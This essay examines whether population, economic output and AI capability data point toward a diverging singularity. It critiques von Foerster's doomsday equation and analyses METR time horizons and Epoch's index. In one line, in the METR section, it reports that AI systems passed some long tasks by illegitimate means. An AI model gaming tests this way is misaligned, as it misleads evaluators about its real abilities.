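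Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers held that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the proportion will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Bostrom suggested that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to think the improvements would continue to superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns.

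One answer is that diminishing returns need not stop an explosion. The halving series still diverges if each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that automated research might raise output by far more than growing difficulty lowers it. Nobody yet knows whether it would. *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author's reply to recent philosophical critics, uses estimates of how research effort translates into better software. For linear programming, the corrected 90% range is 0.82 to 2.42. Only values above 1 would support an explosion, so this estimate doesn't settle the question.

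The other answer is to defend a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which it describes as easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still bring dangerous changes quickly.

Thorstad's objections have much less force against the weaker claim, because their effect compounds over many cycles. Suppose the first cycle of self-improvement makes an AI 50% better, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before. The total improvement would never exceed about 87-fold, short of the two or three orders of magnitude some advocates expect. But the first ten cycles alone would bring a 16-fold improvement, which would take ten months if each cycle took a month.

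## Does the history of population and output point to a divergence?

The best-known attempt to fit a diverging curve to historical data used world population, and the divergence date it gave has now passed. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They wrote that population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

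### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different, because they can communicate and work together against nature. A larger population might then grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises as some power of the population, and fitted the resulting formula to 24 published estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ. The best fit was

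N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t is the year. This is almost exactly a simple hyperbola, with a returns exponent of 2.01. Its typical error was about 7%, over a period in which population rose more than tenfold.

Von Foerster and his coauthors gave a central estimate of 2026.87 for the divergence date, with an error of five and a half years either way. The estimate falls within a day or so of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke.

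The article also estimated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. If growth had been exponential, each would have predicted a later date than the previous ruler.

The table compares the formula with what happened next. The recorded figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

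| Year | Population, formula | Population, recorded | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 4.6% | 1.3% |
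| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The formula predicted almost 27 billion people by 2020, but the world had 7.9 billion. A month before the divergence date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion.

Accounts differ on when the fit broke. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the end of the close fit to the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts it at about 1993. Both dates make sense because the growth rate fell below the curve long before the level did. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and had fallen below the formula's rate by the 1980s. But population had grown faster than the formula in the 1950s and 1960s, so its level stayed ahead until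 the 1990s. Umpleby's 1987 check in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although the growth rate was already well below what the formula required. Someone who checks only the level of a supposedly diverging quantity can therefore notice the break a decade or more late.

Demographers disliked the forecast from the start. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which quotes a news story from *Science*, gives one of their objections, that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. But for two decades it did better than conventional forecasts, which were repeatedly too low. The objection about pregnancy is correct, and resembles Ord's point about generation times. But the formula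 doesn't require a doubling in under nine months until about 18 months before t*, when it already gives 120 billion people. By then, the actual population had been off the curve for three decades.

It did so because people chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). By the 1960 article's calculation, the birth rate would have to halve to hold population steady. Population is still growing, though, because people live longer and because past growth left many people of childbearing age.

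In October 2026 *Science* published a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that this misses the joke. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, who never expected doomsday and wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that adapts. The article partly supports this reading, because it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep population constant. But von Foerster and his co-authors thought such a mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and listed legislation and heavy taxes on large families among the proposals. Birth rates fell in most countries without such measures.

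The date was always less certain than an error of five and a half years suggests. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts the divergence in 2037, and *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it around 2040. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99. This change lowers the returns exponent only from 2.01 to 1.85.

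### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group explained the acceleration only loosely. Kremer, an economist, gave a more exact explanation in two parts. First, inventing something takes the same effort no matter how many people use it, so a larger population, which contains more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster. Second, for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. This follows Malthus's principle that when harvests improved, population grew until income per person fell back to its old level.

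In the simplest version of the model, A is the level of technology, p is population and g is each person's research productivity. The two parts are then

dA/dt = gpA

p ∝ A^(1/(1 − α)),

where 1 − α is the share of income that goes to the owners of land. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of that share, which makes population proportional to the cube of technology. A society that doubles its technology can then support eight times as many people. Put together, the equations give population a growth rate of gp/(1 − α). The growth rate is proportional to the population, as on a simple hyperbola.

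China and India had enormous populations but did not become the richest countries. Kremer argues that this is because ideas spread between countries. Belgium is rich because it can use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere, so the population that matters for technological progress is that of all the places in contact with each other.

This feedback loop can still produce a divergence after a large fall in research productivity. The halving series diverges only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. In Kremer's model, the research workforce grows eightfold with each doubling of technology, so growth can diverge as long as each doubling takes less than eight times as much research as the last. In one of Kremer's variants, an invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. This lowers the returns exponent from 2 to about 1.67,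 which still produces a divergence.

Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back to 1 million BC. Between then and 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold, so the two rose together, though not quite in proportion. He also used the natural experiment created at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and a few smaller places from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the regions that had started with more people generally had better technology and denser populations. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a curve fit, because it compares societies that could not copy each other. However, there were only a handful of them, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

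A fuller version of the model explains why the acceleration ended. Populations can't grow arbitrarily fast. Few have grown by more than about 4% a year for long, and von Foerster's formula required the whole world's population to grow that fast by 2002. Once technology improves faster than population can catch up, income per person rises, and people with high incomes tend to have fewer children. The acceleration therefore weakens the link between technology and population that it depends on. According to TechSpot, adding data up to 2023 also weakens the relation between population and growth that Kremer found. The new observations cover a tiny part of history, but they include the largest populations.

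### From population to output

Economic output might be a better quantity to follow than population, since it can keep accelerating after people stop having large families, but nobody measured it for most of history. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison's income series began only in 1820, so DeLong had to infer earlier incomes. Since income per person changed little before modern times, an ancient output series mostly reflects population, and a good fit to both series does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

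Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*, looked for a common divergence date in about two thousand years of population and output figures and in stock indices, including an American one extended back to the 1790s. They fitted power laws that diverge at an unknown date, and in some versions added oscillations that speed up as that date approaches. The population and output results were both compatible with a divergence in 2052, plus or minus ten years.

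By then population growth had already been falling for thirty years. Johansen and Sornette knew this, and argued that in any real system the formula's infinite peak would be rounded off. They read the slowdown as a sign that the world had begun the transition to a new regime. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both faster and slower growth would then support it. The oscillations also give the formula extra freedom to fit bumps in the data.

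*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) accounts for such bumps by building randomness into its model, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks push it above or below its expected path. Each shock affects later growth by changing the level of output from which it continues. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures and a probability for each. It can also show how surprising each past observation was, given the ones before it.

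When Roodman fitted the model to all the data, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures. Relative to the model's predictions, growth was surprisingly fast during the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly slow in recent decades. In Roodman's fit, the growth rate rises approximately with the square root of output. By a rough calculation, a curve of that kind without random shocks would grow at 6 or 7% a year 28 years before diverging, more than twice as fast as the world economy grew in 2019.

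Roodman didn't expect output to become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it seem. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the model could also produce a collapse. Because the model includes random shocks, it represents uncertainty better than von Foerster's forecast did. But the shocks are departures from a fixed rule, so they don't account for a change in the rule itself, such as the one in population growth after 1960.

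### One curve or several?

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that a single accelerating curve describes history. Many estimates of ancient population are little better than guesses, and estimates of ancient output are even less reliable. Garfinkel argued that the evidence fits at least as well with long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by the spread of farming and by the Industrial Revolution.

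Kremer's own figures show why this objection is serious. The last column of the table gives the growth rate that von Foerster's formula implies for each population size.

| Year | Population | Recorded yearly growth | Growth the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
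| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.86% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | about 0.8% | 4.4% |

Between 4000 BC and AD 1 population rose 24-fold. On a hyperbola its growth rate should have risen about as much, but it did not rise at all. From 1500 to 1900 growth matches the hyperbola very closely in the years shown, although Kremer's figures also include periods with no growth, such as the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded much of Asia and Europe. If growth rates are low at one end of a series and high at the other, a hyperbola will fit it fairly well even if the change came in one or two jumps.

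A recent re-examination of the population data also supports Garfinkel. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, reports that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives 2030 as the divergence date for the hyperbolic period, which ended around 2000. So von Foerster's date was close to the best one for the modern data, but growth during the two millennia that seemed to support it was mostly exponential. Three centuries of hyperbolic growth are also much weaker evidence than twenty would be, because they contain only one large change, the Industrial Revolution.

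Robin Hanson had already proposed an alternative to the single curve in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a small number of exponentials. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial economy. Each mode raised output by a factor of a few hundred before a much faster one replaced it. Hanson found that the switch to industry was smoother than the switch to farming.

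A few exponentials added together can't diverge, so on this reading the past contains no divergence date. An endless sequence of modes could still produce one. If every mode lasted eight doublings and grew a hundred times as fast as the last, the industrial mode would last 120 years, the next 14 months and the one after that about four days, and the whole sequence would end after a little over 121 years. This is the halving series again, except that each term is a hundredth of the one before instead of half. But only three modes are known, and two transitions are very little evidence for a rule, as Hanson acknowledged when he called the case for a coming fourth mode weak.

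If growth follows a hyperbola, a forecaster can see a divergence coming because the growth rate rises ahead of it. If history is a sequence of growth modes, growth can stay level for generations and then change quickly for reasons that earlier growth did not reveal. Steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century is strong evidence against a hyperbola but hardly any evidence against a sequence of modes.

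### Is the modern economy speeding up?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of a singularity in modern data rather than ancient history. He considered an economy in which computing and information keep getting cheaper. If they can easily replace other inputs, so that the elasticity of substitution is above 1, growth eventually accelerates without limit. Well before then, productivity growth should rise, capital should take a larger share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of that capital.

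Most of Nordhaus's tests, which relied mainly on American data, were negative. Productivity growth was not speeding up. The shares of capital in income and of information technology in capital were moving in the direction a singularity would require, but so slowly that the acceleration would be about a century away. These tests improve on curve fitting because they check whether the proposed cause is at work, but they are bound to be slow to detect an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, an economy heading for an explosion looks the same for 75 years as one that isn't. Nordhaus's data also end before the present AI boom.

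The simplest test can be updated with recent growth rates. World output grew by nearly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973, where the account in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) ends. It now grows by about 3% a year. On a hyperbola, the time left before the divergence is 1 divided by the growth rate, so an observer in the early 1960s would have expected the divergence in the early 1980s, and an observer in 2026 would expect it around 2059. The expected date has moved later by more than 75 years in a little over 60 years, which is faster than it would move if growth were exponential.

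AI has so far done little to change this. Jason Furman (2026), an economist and former White House adviser, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The sums invested are huge, but most of the money goes on imports. The gain is about 0.6% if the effects of the accompanying stock market boom are included. The American economy usually grows by 2% a year, so it grows by that much in less than four months.

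Furman's figures also mostly measure spending, which would raise GDP even if the data centres turned out to be useless. A feedback loop requires AI to make the economy more productive, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". But because of weak links, such a change may show up late in GDP.

### If people are no longer the source of ideas

Von Foerster's curve failed because higher output stopped leading to more people after 1960. More researchers still produced more ideas, and ideas still raised output, but hyperbolic growth continues only if every link in the loop holds. The failed date is little evidence about whether a different loop, with another way of turning output into researchers, could diverge.

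AI could provide such a loop. If machines can do research, a richer economy can add researchers by building more computers, even if birth rates don't rise. In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, fully automated research leads to infinite output in finite time through this loop. It could also run much faster than the loop through population growth, since a computer takes weeks to install and a child takes two decades to become an inventor.

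The AI feedback loop would not necessarily be stronger than the population one, though. Under Kremer's assumptions, doubling technology brings eight times as many people to work on the next doubling. Doubling the efficiency of AI software on a fixed stock of chips brings only twice as many AI researchers, so a much smaller increase in the difficulty of each doubling would be enough to stop the acceleration. Spending the extra output on chips would strengthen the loop, within the limits of chip supply.

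A curve fitted to AI data could fail for reasons the data don't show, as happened with population. For most of recorded history, better technology led to more people, and even careful study of the population figures up to 1958 could not have shown that richer parents would want smaller families. For AI, we similarly don't know whether higher output will keep leading to more computing power, or whether more computing power will keep producing useful ideas.

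## Do measures of AI progress point to a divergence date?

Several people have fitted hyperbolas to measures of AI progress, some to estimate a date for the Singularity. These measures cover a far shorter period than population records do. METR's widely shared chart of time horizons goes back only to 2019, and its trend line includes only three models from before 2023.

### How METR measures the time horizon

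METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

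Suppose a system completes half of all two-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It then completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones, and its 99% horizon is only 73 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish 99% horizons partly because they would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on a task, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

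The table shows estimates for some leading models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
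| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–61 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but the doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts later. It is 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. By October 2026, the estimate for models since 2023 had barely changed, at 129 days.

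A super-exponential curve would produce this pattern, with a shorter doubling time for each later starting date. But some of the speed-up came from a change of tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and removed or revised others. This lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models had not changed.

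The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks this long, because the systems had found illegitimate ways to pass. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

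In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

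### Does a hyperbola fit the time horizon?

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends in its original paper, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing.

Later in 2025 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong fitted hyperbolas and an exponential to METR's data, which by then included GPT-5, and reached a different result. The best hyperbola fit more closely, with a total squared error of 0.21 against 1.29 for the exponential. The contributor suggested that people should perhaps expect something like a singularity soon.

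Another contributor checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts equally for every model. On the ordinary scale, a 10% error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon and 24 seconds for a four-minute horizon, so after squaring, the first counts 900 times as much. The original comparison scored both curves on the ordinary scale, where the latest models dominate, which favored the hyperbola because the code had fitted only that curve on that scale.

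When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When the critic fitted both to the logarithms of the horizons, the exponential's error was 1.29 and the hyperbola's was 6.9. The first contributor accepted the correction and edited the post. But the critic also found that a double exponential fitted almost as well as the exponential and an S-curve fitted slightly better, even though the three curves give completely different forecasts.

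Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with newer data and a better method. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This method penalises a curve that closely fits past fluctuations but forecasts badly.

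Two separate straight lines fit the logarithm of METR's horizon best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one for models that don't. A straight line on this scale is an exponential, so the best fit was one exponential followed by a faster one. Several curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

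The test did not quite rule out the LessWrong hyperbola, because a simple hyperbola in the horizon itself was not among the eight candidates. Epoch worked with logarithms, so in its hyperbolic candidate the *logarithm* of the horizon goes to infinity, which makes the horizon diverge much faster than in a simple hyperbola.

### What would an infinite time horizon mean?

Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−λt), so its 50% horizon is 0.693/λ. With one fatal mistake every 10 hours, the horizon is 6.9 hours, and with one every 1,000 hours, it is 693 hours. The horizon becomes infinite only when the mistakes stop. Real systems don't fail at a constant rate, and without that assumption, the horizon is infinite if the success rate stays above 50% for tasks of every length. Even then, more work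 must add almost no risk of failure beyond some task length.

Such a system would be extremely reliable at a certain kind of task, but it need not be unlimited otherwise. Computers already do arithmetic that would take a person centuries, almost without error, so their horizon for arithmetic is practically infinite. The scale also cannot measure superhuman achievements, because a task that nobody can complete has no human completion time. If a hyperbola did fit METR's data, its divergence date would be when AI became perfectly reliable at tasks that people can do, which is a coordinate singularity in Ord's sense.

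METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the shape of the curve, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied.

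### The break in Epoch's index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. Combining them gets around the problem that models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. The method resembles one from school testing. In a companion index for mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

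P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As with Elo ratings in chess, a steady rise in θ multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor every year. (A model that answered every question correctly would get an infinite θ, but only because the exam was too easy.)

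Epoch AI's analysis of data up to September 2026 found that the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has risen by about 14 a year since. It dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024, with a 90% acceleration, and had found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is good, but estimates of its date differ by months and those of its size vary widely.

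Progress on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line with no break. Epoch notes that the three measures with a break focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident that there was no break.

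A break can be a sign of a diverging curve, since a hyperbola also gets steeper. If the quantity behind the index were hyperbolic, its slope on this scale would be inversely proportional to the time left before t*. The slope was 6 over a period centred on early 2024 and 14 over a period centred on mid-2025. A hyperbola that matched both would have diverged around August 2026.

A curve with a divergence date would also have grown steeper throughout the reasoning era, but the index did not. Its top score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026. Epoch's straight line gave a top score between 165 and 166 for September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that testers were using that month.

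A one-time change of method explains these numbers better than a smooth feedback loop does, and another new method could bring another break. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, but expected growth to slow again by 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and a share cannot keep growing at that pace.

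Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can tell whether AI progress is really speeding up, because no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. This is a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from a gentle bend in the curve, since a different scale could straighten it. The objection has less force against a sudden break, because a smooth change of scale cannot create a kink at one date.

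### Is progress speeding up again?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a more recent change inside one company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

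The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would make it direct evidence of a feedback loop. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

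Catching up may partly explain why Anthropic progressed faster than the field. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind the record in November 2025 and held the record by June 2026. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points, while the record rose by 9.4.

Analysts also disagree about whether the new data show a steeper slope or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the internal models rule this out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds a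 fixed amount once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead.

If METR's two rates are read as points on a hyperbola, the curve diverges late in 2027. The same assumption gave August 2026 for Epoch's index above. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 for METR's acceleration gives dates from the beginning of 2027 to about 2039. These dates reflect only the uncertainty about the acceleration, not the uncertainty about whether the curve is a hyperbola.

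### A Singularity on a Tuesday

In a half-joking blog post from February 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted the hyperbola y = k/(t* − t) + c to each of five series: scores on a language-model exam called MMLU, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the intervals between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He tried many values of t*, the date at which the curve diverges, to see which fitted best.

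For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as t* moved further away, so the best date was the latest one Pedersen had allowed. As he put it, "A distant hyperbola degenerates into a line." If a record covers five years and t* is 100 years from its start, the hyperbola differs from a straight line by at most about 1.3% of its total rise. When a hyperbola is fitted to roughly linear data, the best date is therefore just the latest one the search allowed.

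Only the count of papers had a finite best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Removing all the other series does not change that date. When a reader pointed out three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The code-share series had only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits perfectly.

The paper count may be an ordinary exponential, although Pedersen concluded that the papers were "actually going hyperbolic" and that people's excitement about AI was accelerating while the machines improved steadily. He compared each hyperbola only with other hyperbolas, and any series that curves upwards will have a finite best date, so finding one doesn't show that the series is hyperbolic. For example, fitting his curve to a perfect exponential that grows at 50% a year for five years gives a date about three years after the last data point.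 With more data the date moves later, like Kelly's mirage.

His conclusion about the machines also depends on the measures he used. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not have followed a hyperbola for long, however much the models improved. He took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

### Do the mathematics results show a steeper curve?

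In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Four days later OpenAI released the exact exponent of matrix multiplication and solutions to two major problems in optimisation. On 4 December it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

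Steady progress can produce this pattern, even though it looks like a curve going vertical after more than a century in which no one resolved the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems whose difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Suppose also that AI ability rises by 3.5 points every quarter, the rate of Epoch's straight line, and that AI solves a problem as soon as its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty.

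| Quarter | AI ability | Problems solved in the quarter | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 163 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 166.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 170 | 34 | 50 |
| 3 | 173.5 | 34 | 84 |
| 4 | 177 | 14 | 98 |

Ability rose by the same amount each quarter, but the total number of problems solved rose from 2 to 16 to 50 over two quarters, which an observer might well call explosive. The solutions clustered because the problems were similarly difficult, all just beyond what the best human mathematicians could do.

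The index fits this account. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, 4 points above its general score. If the two scales are comparable, mathematics was only three or four months ahead of the overall trend. Astra scored 164 on software, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Changes in effort could also produce a cluster. Companies had reason to work on famous problems once they had a chance of solving them, and 10,000 agents are a large investment in one problem. We also don't know how many other problems the companies tried and failed to solve. A better test of pace would use a list of problems chosen in advance and give each new model the same computing budget.

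None of this rules out a steeper curve. Forecasts are more informative than a count of achievements, and at least one forecast was far too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it must do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The model had nearly exhausted the test tasks, however, so the only confident estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour.

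So the same model was almost exactly on trend by Epoch's general index and years ahead of trend on this narrower measure. We can't tell from one model whether the curve for the narrower measure has become steeper or has jumped once. Although the mathematics results are strong evidence of how capable AI has become, they are weak evidence of how its abilities grew over time.

### How much could the data show?

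To see how hard it is to detect a distant divergence, suppose the time horizon follows a power of a hyperbola. METR has three years of data, over which the doubling time averages 131 days. The table shows the largest gap there would be between the best-fitting exponential and the true curve during those three years.

| Time from the end of the data to t* | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time at the end | Largest gap from the best exponential |
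|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 242 days | 61 days | 63% |
| 7 years | 156 days | 109 days | 14% |
| 27 years | 138 days | 124 days | 4% |
| Never | 131 days | 131 days | 0% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so a gap of 14% would be undetectable in any one model's estimate. Combining many models helps, since some errors cancel out. But METR uses the same tasks for every model, and an error in those tasks can change the shape of the whole curve. Changing the tasks in January 2026 shortened the average doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, from 165 to 131. A divergence seven years away would change the doubling time by only 47 days over the entire record.

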